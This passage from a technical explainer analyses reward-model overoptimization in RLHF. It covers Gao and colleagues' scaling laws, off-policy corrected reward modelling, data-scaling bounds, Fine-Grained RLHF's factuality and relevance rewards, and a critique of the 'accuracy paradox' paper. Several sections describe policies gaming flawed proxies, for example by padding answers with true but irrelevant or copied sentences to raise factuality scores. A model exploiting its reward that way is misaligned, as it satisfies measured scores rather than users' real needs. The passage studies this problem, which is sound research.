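To describe those averages, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence follows from $n$ alone, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to about 5.9 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. The average gold reward then follows

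$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Gains come faster with a larger $\alpha$ and erode sooner with a larger $\beta$. The peaks occur where the derivatives are zero, which means $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$ for reinforcement learning.

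| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

$\alpha/2\beta$ is the distance at which the maximum score occurs, although a caption in the paper calls it the maximum score itself. Best-of-n loses everything it gained at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right at the start of training.

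Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then fitted a new experiment that went up to 60,000. They chose the formula for reinforcement learning because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried. They have no theory that predicts either curve.

With larger proxy reward models, the policy could be optimized further before gold reward began to fall. Under reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased. Because the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a modest fall in $\beta$ makes it much higher and moves it much farther out. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, gold reward peaks at 1.8, at a distance of 4.5. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to a distance of 10.3.

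More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced its decline, at least above the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow a simple pattern as the dataset grew. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

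Surprisingly, the KL penalty affected where the policy stopped but not the gold reward at any given divergence, so it worked like ending policy training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so Gao and colleagues switched it off in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. In the three-answer example, $\lambda$ similarly determines which row of the table the policy ends up in but doesn't change the values in the rows.

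However, divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same gain, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither score.

These laws describe what happens when a policy optimizes against a flawed reward model. Apart from the test with four epochs, the experiments did not vary the length of reward-model training, so they don't show whether over-training lowers $\alpha$, raises $\beta$, or does neither.

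### Noise alone doesn't make quality fall

An over-trained reward model may have memorized its labelers' mistakes. It is tempting to conclude that its scores become noisy and that the noise ruins the policy. Gao and colleagues give a formula that speaks against the simplest version of this story. Let the proxy score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is noise that doesn't depend on it. If both follow normal distributions, then

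$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction at the end is the share of a response's above-average score that reflects true reward. If noise and true reward have equal variance, the share is one half, so a response that scores three points above average has an expected true reward 1.5 points above average. The same formula holds approximately for noise with any distribution, if the noise stays within narrow bounds.

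The fraction remains positive however large the noise is, so this kind of noise makes the policy improve less than its scores suggest but doesn't make it worse. The gold scores fell in the experiments, so something else must have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

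If extra epochs merely added independent noise to every new score, that noise could not, on its own, explain falling factuality or relevance.

Memorized mistakes may not be of that kind, though. In the bandit of Zhu and colleagues, training left the score of a well-tested arm nearly right and sent the score of a barely tested one to infinity. Suppose a reward model's errors average zero for every type of answer but vary more for unfamiliar types:

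| Type of answer | Share of samples | True reward | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 1% | 0 | 2 |

If the errors are normally distributed, about 96% of the answers that score above 3 are unfamiliar, and selecting those high scorers lowers the average true reward from 0.99 to about 0.04. This happens because the reward model's errors are largest where the answers are worst, which violates the formula's assumption of independence, even though the model has no bias toward unfamiliar answers here. Over-training could harm a policy in the same way if it increases errors on rare types of answer more than on common ones, but the scaling experiments do not test this hypothesis.

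### Would unlimited data solve the problem?

More human judgments may not remove the errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited policy training.

Their argument compares two reward models. Let $\mathcal{L}_\pi(r)$ be the expected loss of reward model $r$ on pairs of responses from policy $\pi$. The model $r^\circ$ has the lowest possible loss on pairs from the starting policy $\pi_1$, and $r^*$ has the lowest possible loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi_i$. By definition,

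$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(r^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(r^*).$$

Policy training requires $r^*$, the best reward model for the policy's current responses. But the comparisons are between responses from $\pi_1$, so collecting more of them brings the trained reward model closer to $r^\circ$, the best reward model for $\pi_1$'s responses. $r^*$ and $r^\circ$ are guaranteed to perform equally well only before the policy changes from $\pi_1$. After that, each policy update generally uses the wrong reward.

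The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent human judgment everywhere. For example, a reward model might only be able to multiply the number of names and dates in an answer by some weight. The best weight is positive for short answers but may be negative for long, padded ones, and no amount of data on short answers would show that. A reward model flexible enough to fit both groups would not have this conflict. Because a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, unlimited data from $\pi_1$ would include enough padded answers for the flexible model to fit those too.

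Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model generally can't represent the true human reward exactly. That is plausible, but it's hard to say how much this limitation matters for a network with billions of parameters. Either way, the rarity of answers like C causes problems with the finite datasets developers have.

### Retraining the reward model for the current policy

The obvious cure is to have people judge the new policy's answers, but this costs money and time. The alternative that Ackermann and colleagues propose reuses the old judgments and gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The method is called importance weighting, and the weight of a pair is

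$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In the three-answer example, the policy with $\lambda = 1/10$ writes C about 990 times as often as the starting policy did, and A about 1/22 as often. A comparison of A with C therefore gets a weight of about 44. A comparison of A with B gets a weight of less than one ten-millionth, because the policy almost never writes B. Retraining with these weights would concentrate on the comparisons that expose the error about C.

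Only about six of 10,000 comparisons from the starting policy are between A and C, so those six judgments would determine almost the entire result. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which reflects this problem.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. In the example, the A–C comparison originally outweighs the A–B comparison by about 485 million to one, but by only 1.02 to one after flattening. Long answers can differ in probability by much larger factors, so the flattened weights would vary somewhat more in practice, but the correction would still be much weaker than the theory calls for.

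The full procedure, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, alternates between training the policy and retraining the reward model. The policy trains for 100,000 samples, and then the reward model retrains on the original comparisons, with a new weight on each comparison. From then on, the KL penalty measures divergence from the policy at that point instead of the original policy, because the reward model should now be accurate near the newer one. PPO's value model starts over, and the cycle repeats.

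The method worked well in a toy problem with a bumpy reward surface, a reward model with only four hidden units, and two-dimensional actions instead of text. The weights did not need flattening in this problem. Standard PPO improved at first and then got worse, while the corrected version came close to the best possible policy after three rounds.

For the language-model experiments, the starting policies wrote about 278,000 pairs of responses, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork-Reward served as the gold model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer:

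| Policy and task | Standard training | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Standard training means PPO, except for Pythia 6.9B, which used GRPO, a related algorithm. The corrected method outperformed standard training in every row, by wide margins on summaries and small ones on chatbot requests. It also did better when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as labeler and judge, scoring 70.4% against PPO's 57.0%. Retraining the reward model twice added about a fifth to the running time. However, only the first row averages over several random seeds, and the 47.3% baseline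 for Pythia 2.8B looks unusually weak.

One of the printed samples shows a factual error. A woman asks Reddit whether she should buy her boyfriend an expensive video game. The PPO policy's summary states that he already has the game, while the corrected policy's summary describes her plan correctly. A single example proves little, but a win rate would not reveal this kind of error.

It is less clear that better scoring produced these gains. Ackermann and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately, using Pythia 1B on summaries with a single seed:

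| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a fresh value model | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one correction | 68.6% |
| Full method, two corrections | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points and does not change the reward model. The original reward model was evidently still useful further from the starting policy than the penalty had allowed PPO to go. The baseline seems to have stopped before the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured.

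A weaker penalty improved ordinary PPO, though no setting that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the full method. The reweighting itself may have added one to four points, but this is uncertain because PPO's win rates varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Raising the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.03 produced no consistent trend, even though it brings the weights closer to what the theory prescribes.

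Retraining the reward model more often gave worse results, even though in theory it needs an update after every policy step. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value model gives poor estimates for a while after each reset. They measured the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's output only in the toy problem. The argument about distribution shift is logically sound without these experiments, but the language-model results are weaker evidence for it than the win rates suggest.

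### What a hundred times more comparisons would buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The derivation treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. For any policy and any way of using the comparisons, the gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy then satisfies

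$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The number of comparisons limits how good a response the policy can find. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other responses, so picking one of those yields an average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about $2pM$ draws, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it.

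The limit from divergence has a similar explanation. Picking the best of $N$ responses produces a KL divergence of about $\log N$, so a limit of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses. To cover every possible policy, the proof uses an inequality from information theory to show that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

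Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this upper bound. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compare every pair and pick the highest-ranked response that the divergence budget allows. When both $M$ and $K$ are large, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the bound. Noisy labels slow convergence but don't change the form of the law.

They tested the law on language models, using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. It labeled 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 chatbot prompts. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one epoch on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they varied $n$ in best-of-n and recorded the highest average gold reward.

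For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the proposed curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data for this proxy can't separate it from the proposed law. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$. The slow growth also persisted when random labeling reversed about a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted responses by $e^{r/\lambda}$ instead of choosing the best one.

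These results are stronger evidence that returns diminish steeply than they are for the exact formula. The experiments enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two prompts for 600 comparisons to a thousand for 300,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and a trained policy can write answers that the starting model would almost never produce.

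In its simplest form, the law makes extra data look expensive. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 300{,}000}{\ln 3{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.6}{8.0}} \approx 1.25.$$

With a hundred times as many judgments, the policy improves by about a quarter more, but only if its divergence budget also grows. This estimate omits the constant in the fitted curves and assumes that every response is relevant to every prompt. If only one response in a hundred were relevant to a given prompt, the same increase in data would raise the ceiling on improvement by about half.

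The law describes a reward ceiling that levels off, but Gao and colleagues measured a reward that falls. Part of the difference comes from the reward model Aouad and colleagues use to reach their ceiling. It scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons, so an untested response gets an average score. The policy's expected proxy reward therefore equals its expected true reward, and overoptimization can't occur. Answer C would score near the average until labelers had judged it. An ordinary reward model instead extrapolates from the names and dates in familiar answers and may give C the highest score.

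The ceiling holds however developers use the comparisons. Training for more epochs repeats the same judgments, which leaves $M$ unchanged. The extra epochs can bring an under-trained reward model closer to the ceiling or push an over-trained one further below it, but only new judgments can raise the ceiling.

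## How are factuality and relevance turned into rewards?

A reward model trained on overall preferences gives each answer a single score. If an answer about Canada's prime minister scores badly, the cause could be a wrong date or a digression, and the score doesn't show which. Fine-Grained RLHF, developed by Wu and colleagues, replaces this score with separate rewards for different kinds of error. People mark the individual errors in an answer, a separate reward model learns to detect each kind, and the policy receives rewards throughout its answer instead of once at the end. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) later reused the dataset and reward models to test how a reward model's accuracy affects factuality and relevance.

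### What the annotators marked

The questions in QA-Feedback come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions that need more than a one-line answer. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the facts. Wu and colleagues divided the questions into 3,853 training, 500 development and 948 test examples. They fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. The fine-tuned model then wrote one answer to each remaining training question and each development question. Fifteen crowd workers who had passed a qualification test marked the errors in these answers.

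Workers highlighted relevance errors (including repetition and incoherence) and factual errors. They also marked sentences in the passages that contained information missing from the answer, then rewrote the answer to fix all these problems. This took about six minutes per question, the same time as comparing four answers in pairs. Of the highlighted spans, 76% were relevance errors and 24% were factual errors, though workers didn't check the facts in anything they had already marked as irrelevant. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

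Background information counted as relevant only if a human-written reference answer used it. Workers could see that reference, but the relevance reward model does not receive it as input, so it has to predict which background information the reference's writer chose to include.

Two workers each annotated the same 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons) had a relevance error in 83% of cases. They agreed on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92% of cases, and on whether an answer was complete in 85%. These percentages include agreement by chance. For example, two workers who each called 75% of answers incomplete at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

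### Three reward models and their mistakes

All three reward models start from Longformer-base, a small language model that reads long texts but doesn't write any.

| | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | Sub-sentence | Sentence | Whole answer |
| Sees the passages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training labels | 15,438 sub-sentences, 48% with errors | 5,011 sentences, 32% with errors | 6,821 pairs of answers |
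| Reward before weighting | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | Any number |
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 77.8% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy of always guessing "no error", or of a coin toss between answers | 52% | 68% | 50% |
| F1 score for errors | 68.5% | 67.5% | None |

The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input and classifies each sub-sentence as containing an error or not. Wu and colleagues left out the passages because, intuitively, they aren't needed to detect irrelevance. The factuality model also takes the passages as input, and it classifies whole sentences in the same way. Its training data excludes sentences whose only error is irrelevance, because nobody had checked their facts. But during policy training it scores every sentence, including irrelevant ones, so the design introduces some distribution shift.

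The completeness model uses the pairwise loss from ordinary reward modelling, but no human compared the answers. For each part of a worker's corrected answer, the researchers found the passage sentence that shared the most words with it. They did the same for four new answers from the fine-tuned model, then compared these in pairs. The winner was the answer that missed fewer of the sentences matched to the worker's answer, with no penalty for extra text.

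The factuality model is the most accurate, but it beats a constant guess by only about 10 points, compared with 17 for relevance and 21 for completeness. The constant-guess figures come from the training labels, so they may be slightly off for the development set. The least accurate versions that Chen and colleagues trained reached 64% on factuality and 49% on relevance, which suggests that the constant-guess figures are roughly right.

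The F1 score combines the share of real errors that a model catches with the share of its error flags that are correct. Together with the accuracy, it gives a rough idea of how often each model errs in each direction. Let $TP$ be the share of all sentences that the factuality model correctly flags as false. It is wrong on 22.2% of sentences, so

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.222} = 0.675, \qquad TP \approx 0.23.$$

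If 32% of the sentences contain errors, the reward model correctly flags about 72% of the false sentences and wrongly flags about 20% of the correct ones. A policy therefore gets credit for more than a quarter of its false sentences. The same calculation for relevance gives 69% and 30%.

Wu and colleagues examined 20 mistakes by each of these two models. All 20 of the relevance model's mistakes concerned background information, as expected for a model that isn't given the reference answer. It rarely flagged a direct answer to the question as irrelevant. The factuality model often made mistakes on sentences that paraphrased the passages, and did better on sentences copied from them. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers had marked were in direct answers, such as a made-up figure or a random name from a passage, and the model detected more than 80% of those.

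For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary reward model on 14,981 human preferences between answers. It predicted only 57.2% of preferences correctly, which they take as a sign that overall quality is harder to judge than a specific fault. That is plausible for human labels, but the completeness model's 70.9% is a weak comparison because its labels come from a mechanical rule, which is probably more consistent than people are.

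The researchers trained the relevance and factuality models for 50 epochs on 2,835 annotated answers and the other two models for 30, far longer than the one-epoch rule recommends. They then kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the development set. They don't report which epoch that was or any held-out losses, so held-out loss may already have been rising when accuracy peaked. The accuracies in the table come from the same development set, so they are probably slightly too high.

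### A reward for each token

Fine-Grained RLHF adds up the three models' outputs, each with its own weight, and subtracts the usual KL penalty. The reward for token $a_t$, which follows the text $s_t$, is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s output for segment $j$ of the answer, $L_k$ is the number of segments, and $T_j^k$ is the position of that segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one at that position and zero elsewhere, so the policy receives the reward for each segment as soon as the segment ends. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, with $\beta = 0.3$.

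The fine-tuned model's real answer to the Canadian question had two sentences. The first correctly had Borden in office from 1911 to 1920, and the second made answer B's mistake of having Meighen serve from 1920 to 1926. Neither has a comma, so each is also a single sub-sentence. Suppose the reward models judge both correctly and the completeness score is 0.2. Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

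| Last token of | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | | 0.80 |
| Second sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.06 | −0.14 |

The answer's total reward is 0.66. Correcting Meighen's dates would raise it to 1.66, and the entire difference comes from the reward given at the end of the sentence that contained the mistake.

With these weights, adding a true but irrelevant sentence can also increase the total reward. Suppose the policy adds "He led the Conservative Party from 1920 to 1926 and from 1941 to 1942." If the passages support this, the sentence loses 0.3 for irrelevance and gains 0.5 for factuality, a net gain of 0.2. By the formula for the optimal policy, that multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by $e^{0.2/0.3}$, or about 1.9. With a comma before "and", the sentence would have two irrelevant sub-sentences,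 so it would lose 0.6 for irrelevance and 0.1 overall. These calculations ignore any change in completeness.

### When overconfidence reaches the policy

Relevance and factuality rewards have fixed values. A sentence gets +0.5 whether the factuality model gives it a 51% or a 99% probability of being sound. If over-training only raises the model's confidence in decisions it would have made anyway, the policy receives the same rewards as before. With fixed values, the overfitting in the earlier reward model, whose held-out loss climbed from 0.50 to 0.93 while its accuracy stayed at 80%, would not affect the policy.

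A flipped decision, on the other hand, has its full effect however small the change that caused it. If one sentence moves from 51% to 49%, the policy loses a whole point. Longer training therefore affects these two rewards only if it changes decisions on the policy's own sentences, and held-out loss doesn't measure that.

The completeness reward has no such protection, because the policy receives the raw score times 0.3. If over-training doubled every gap between completeness scores, it would have the same effect as raising that weight to 0.6. The balance between the three rewards would shift towards longer answers even though no ranking had changed.

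### More factual, but hardly more relevant

Wu and colleagues trained one policy with PPO against the three reward models and another against the preference model. The same crowd workers then marked errors in each system's answers to 200 test questions. Both policies made far fewer factual errors than the fine-tuned model they started from. Relevance errors changed little, falling slightly for the policy trained against the three reward models and rising for the one trained against the preference model.

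All of this is visible in the answers about Canada. The preference-trained policy corrected Meighen's dates, then added the sentence about the Conservative Party. The fine-grained policy corrected the dates and stopped there. (The researchers chose this example, so it illustrates the result without adding to the evidence.)

Workers judged the fine-grained policy more complete than the preference-trained one in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. For overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained policy in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained one in 24.5%. That difference, 61 questions against 49, could easily be due to chance.

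The automatic scores, averaged over three training runs, follow the same order. Relevance and factuality are the shares of sub-sentences and sentences that the reward models passed as free of error:

| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 human answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Fine-tuned on all human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Preference RLHF | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
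| Fine-Grained RLHF | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

The reward models that produced these scores also trained the fine-grained policy, so that policy's scores in the table are proxy rewards. The human evaluation is better evidence, and its results agree with the scores.

### What happens when the balance changes

Relevance and completeness trade off against each other. During training, the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. The factuality reward rose throughout. Wu and colleagues explored the trade-off by varying the weight on relevance and keeping the other two weights fixed. The last column below is a rough estimate of how much text per answer the factuality model flagged. It is the average answer length times the share of flagged sentences, which assumes that all sentences are equally long.

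| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 15 |

(The paper gives no unit for length. Since answers had a limit of 200 tokens, it is most likely tokens.)

The researchers conclude that a stronger relevance reward shortens answers and induces more factual errors, because the policy draws less on the passages. The estimate in the last column suggests that answer length itself explains part of this result. Between the first two rows, the factuality score rises by more than five points while the amount of flagged text stays the same, so the longer answers seem to contain just as many false statements but more true ones. Padding is therefore likely to raise factuality when it is measured as a share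 of sentences.

Removing one reward model at a time had larger effects, here on the development set:

| Reward models used | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 97 | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 26 |
| All three | 102 | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 18 |
| No relevance model | 179 | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 41 |
| No factuality model | 78 | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 28 |
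| No completeness model | 94 | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 19 |

Flagged text fell from 26 to 18 with all three models, even though answers got slightly longer, so dilution can't explain the main gain in factuality.

Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages and nearly reached the length limit. Both remaining rewards favour this, because copied sentences usually pass the factuality check and can only help completeness. When asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, this policy recounted the shipwreck and the salvage, then gave the total cost twice. Such answers had a lower factuality score, but the score is hard to interpret because the factuality model had hardly any training labels for irrelevant sentences.

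Without the factuality model, the policy's answers became short, direct and often false. One answer gave about $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship, but in the passage that sum covers the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The answer is on topic, so this error should not lower its relevance score, and this policy had the highest relevance score of all.

These ablations hint at what over-training could do, since a reward model that gave random scores would affect the policy roughly as if it were missing. If this happened to the factuality model, answers would probably become less factual but *more* relevant. If it happened to the relevance model, answers would be long and copied, and would score lower on both factuality and relevance. Only severe over-training would make the scores random, though, and the ablations don't cover the milder case in which a model gets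 somewhat worse.

### Factuality rewards since 2025

Researchers still use marked spans, though not always to train a reward model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) ask annotators to mark what they like and dislike in a response. The base model rewrites the disliked spans from left to right, and the researchers train the policy directly on comparisons between each version and the next.

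For factuality, many developers in 2025 and 2026 have replaced human marking with a chain of language models. One model splits the answer into separate claims, a search system retrieves evidence for each claim, and another model judges whether the evidence supports it. Answer B might yield the claims that Meighen was the ninth prime minister, that he took office in 1920, and that he stayed until 1926. Only the first two are supported, so a reward equal to the share of supported claims would be 2/3, where the sentence-level model would give −1. A policy can get a perfect share by making one safe claim, so developers usually add a reward for detail or relevance. If the judge is a general-purpose model with no further training, there is no reward model to over-train, although the judge's errors can still distort the policy's training. Because running the whole chain on every sampled answer is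 slow, some developers use it only to label comparisons and then train an ordinary reward model on those, which can again be over-trained.

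## Did less accurate reward models produce more factual and relevant answers?

Chen and colleagues report that, in their experiments on QA-Feedback, policies trained against moderately accurate reward models scored higher on factuality, relevance and completeness than policies trained against the most accurate ones. They attribute this "accuracy paradox" to overfitting. If they are right, the paper is unusually direct evidence that training a reward model too long makes answers worse. But the evidence for overfitting is weak, and some of the paper's details suggest other causes.

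### Checkpoints from 2 steps to 5,730

To get reward models of different accuracy, Chen and colleagues trained a Longformer-base model for each task and used checkpoints from different points in training:

| Reward model | Training steps | Epochs at the last step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | about 11 | 64% to 77% |
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | about 24 | 49% to 69% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | about 20 | 44% to 70% |

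The paper gives steps but not epochs. The epoch figures assume the batch sizes that Wu and colleagues used for the original reward models.

The earliest checkpoints are practically untrained. After two steps, a reward model has processed about 48 annotated answers, and the lowest relevance accuracy, 49%, is no better than chance. The text does not define "moderate" accuracy numerically, but the middle of the factuality range is about 70%, and a model that labeled every sentence correct would reach roughly 64% to 68%. A moderately accurate factuality model may therefore have learned little about which sentences are false.

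The policies were T5-small (about 60 million parameters), T5-base (about 220 million) and T5-large (about 770 million). After supervised fine-tuning, each was trained with PPO, using settings from Wu and colleagues. Each run sampled up to 80,000 answers, four per question, or about five passes through the training questions. The KL coefficient was 0.3, and the value model was a T5-base model for every policy size.

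Training also stops if the policy's divergence from its starting model exceeds 20. If the unit is nats, that is a loose limit, since picking the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of only 5.9. The paper doesn't report which runs reached the limit. If some did, their policies trained for less time than the others, which could explain part of any difference between reward models.

It is also unclear whether each policy was trained only on the reward being tested, such as factuality, or on all three rewards with only the tested reward model varying. This matters because the rewards trade off against each other, so leaving one out changes the scores for the others.

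To compare the policies, Chen and colleagues scored their answers with three further reward models, which they describe as independent and highly accurate.

### A different pattern for each task

The best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model in all three tasks, and Chen and colleagues say that the finding held for all three policy sizes. They then compared two reward models per task, the one behind the best policy and the most accurate one. For T5-small, the first differed from the second as follows:

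| Task | Rewards during training | Policy's KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Higher, more variable | Lower, less variable |
| Factuality | Higher, less variable | Higher, less variable |
| Completeness | Lower, more variable | Higher, more variable |

No column has the same entry in all three rows. Chen and colleagues interpret each task separately. They describe the winning relevance model as "aggressive" and say it stimulates relevant answers, while they describe the winning completeness model as "conservative" and say it ensures a thorough assessment. They offered these explanations after seeing the results, and could probably have explained almost any pattern in a similar way.

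The paper also contradicts itself about factuality. Its results section describes the winning model's rewards as higher and less variable, but its later analysis describes the winning models' rewards as higher and more varied in both the relevance and factuality tasks. The analysis claims that this variety let the policies explore a wider range of answers, but for factuality, that explanation relies on the opposite of the reported result.

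The two observations about factuality rewards may be the same observation. The reward for a sentence is either +0.5 or −0.5. If a reward model passes 80% of sentences, the rewards average 0.3 and have a variance of 0.16. If it passes 90%, they average 0.4 and the variance falls to 0.09. Once more than half of the sentences pass, a higher average always means a lower variance, at least if both are calculated over single sentences.

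Higher rewards don't necessarily mean better answers either, because a lenient reward model would give higher and less variable rewards for the same text. A lenient model might also change how the policy writes. If nearly every sentence earns +0.5, the policy can increase its reward by adding sentences, and the easiest ones to add are copied from the passages. Wu and colleagues' weighting experiment suggests that such padding can raise the factuality score, at least up to a point. Longer answers may therefore explain some of the winning factuality checkpoint's success, but Chen and colleagues don't report answer lengths.

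### Could overfitting be the cause?

Chen and colleagues write that overly accurate reward models can "result in overfitting" and so make the language model generalize worse. They don't say whether the reward model overfits to its human labels or the language model overfits to the reward model, and neither explanation has much support.

A reward model that has overfitted its labels predicts new judgments less accurately. If overfitting reduced accuracy in these runs, the accuracy of later checkpoints would have dropped back into the moderate range. The paradox would then mean that overfitted reward models trained the best policies.

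The paper lists the range of steps and the range of accuracies separately, so it is unclear whether any such late checkpoints were used. A factuality checkpoint with 70% accuracy could come from step 100 or step 1,200. Each series plausibly stops where accuracy peaked. Wu and colleagues planned 50 epochs for the factuality model, about 5,900 steps, and kept the most accurate checkpoint, whereas this series ends at step 1,256 with a top accuracy that matches theirs. If each series does stop at its peak, every moderately accurate checkpoint came from before it. The experiment would then compare under-trained reward models with a well-trained one, and would not test over-training that lowers accuracy.

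The reward models may also have become overconfident, and the paper reports no held-out losses that would rule this out. But overconfidence can't explain the factuality and relevance results, because those rewards have fixed values.

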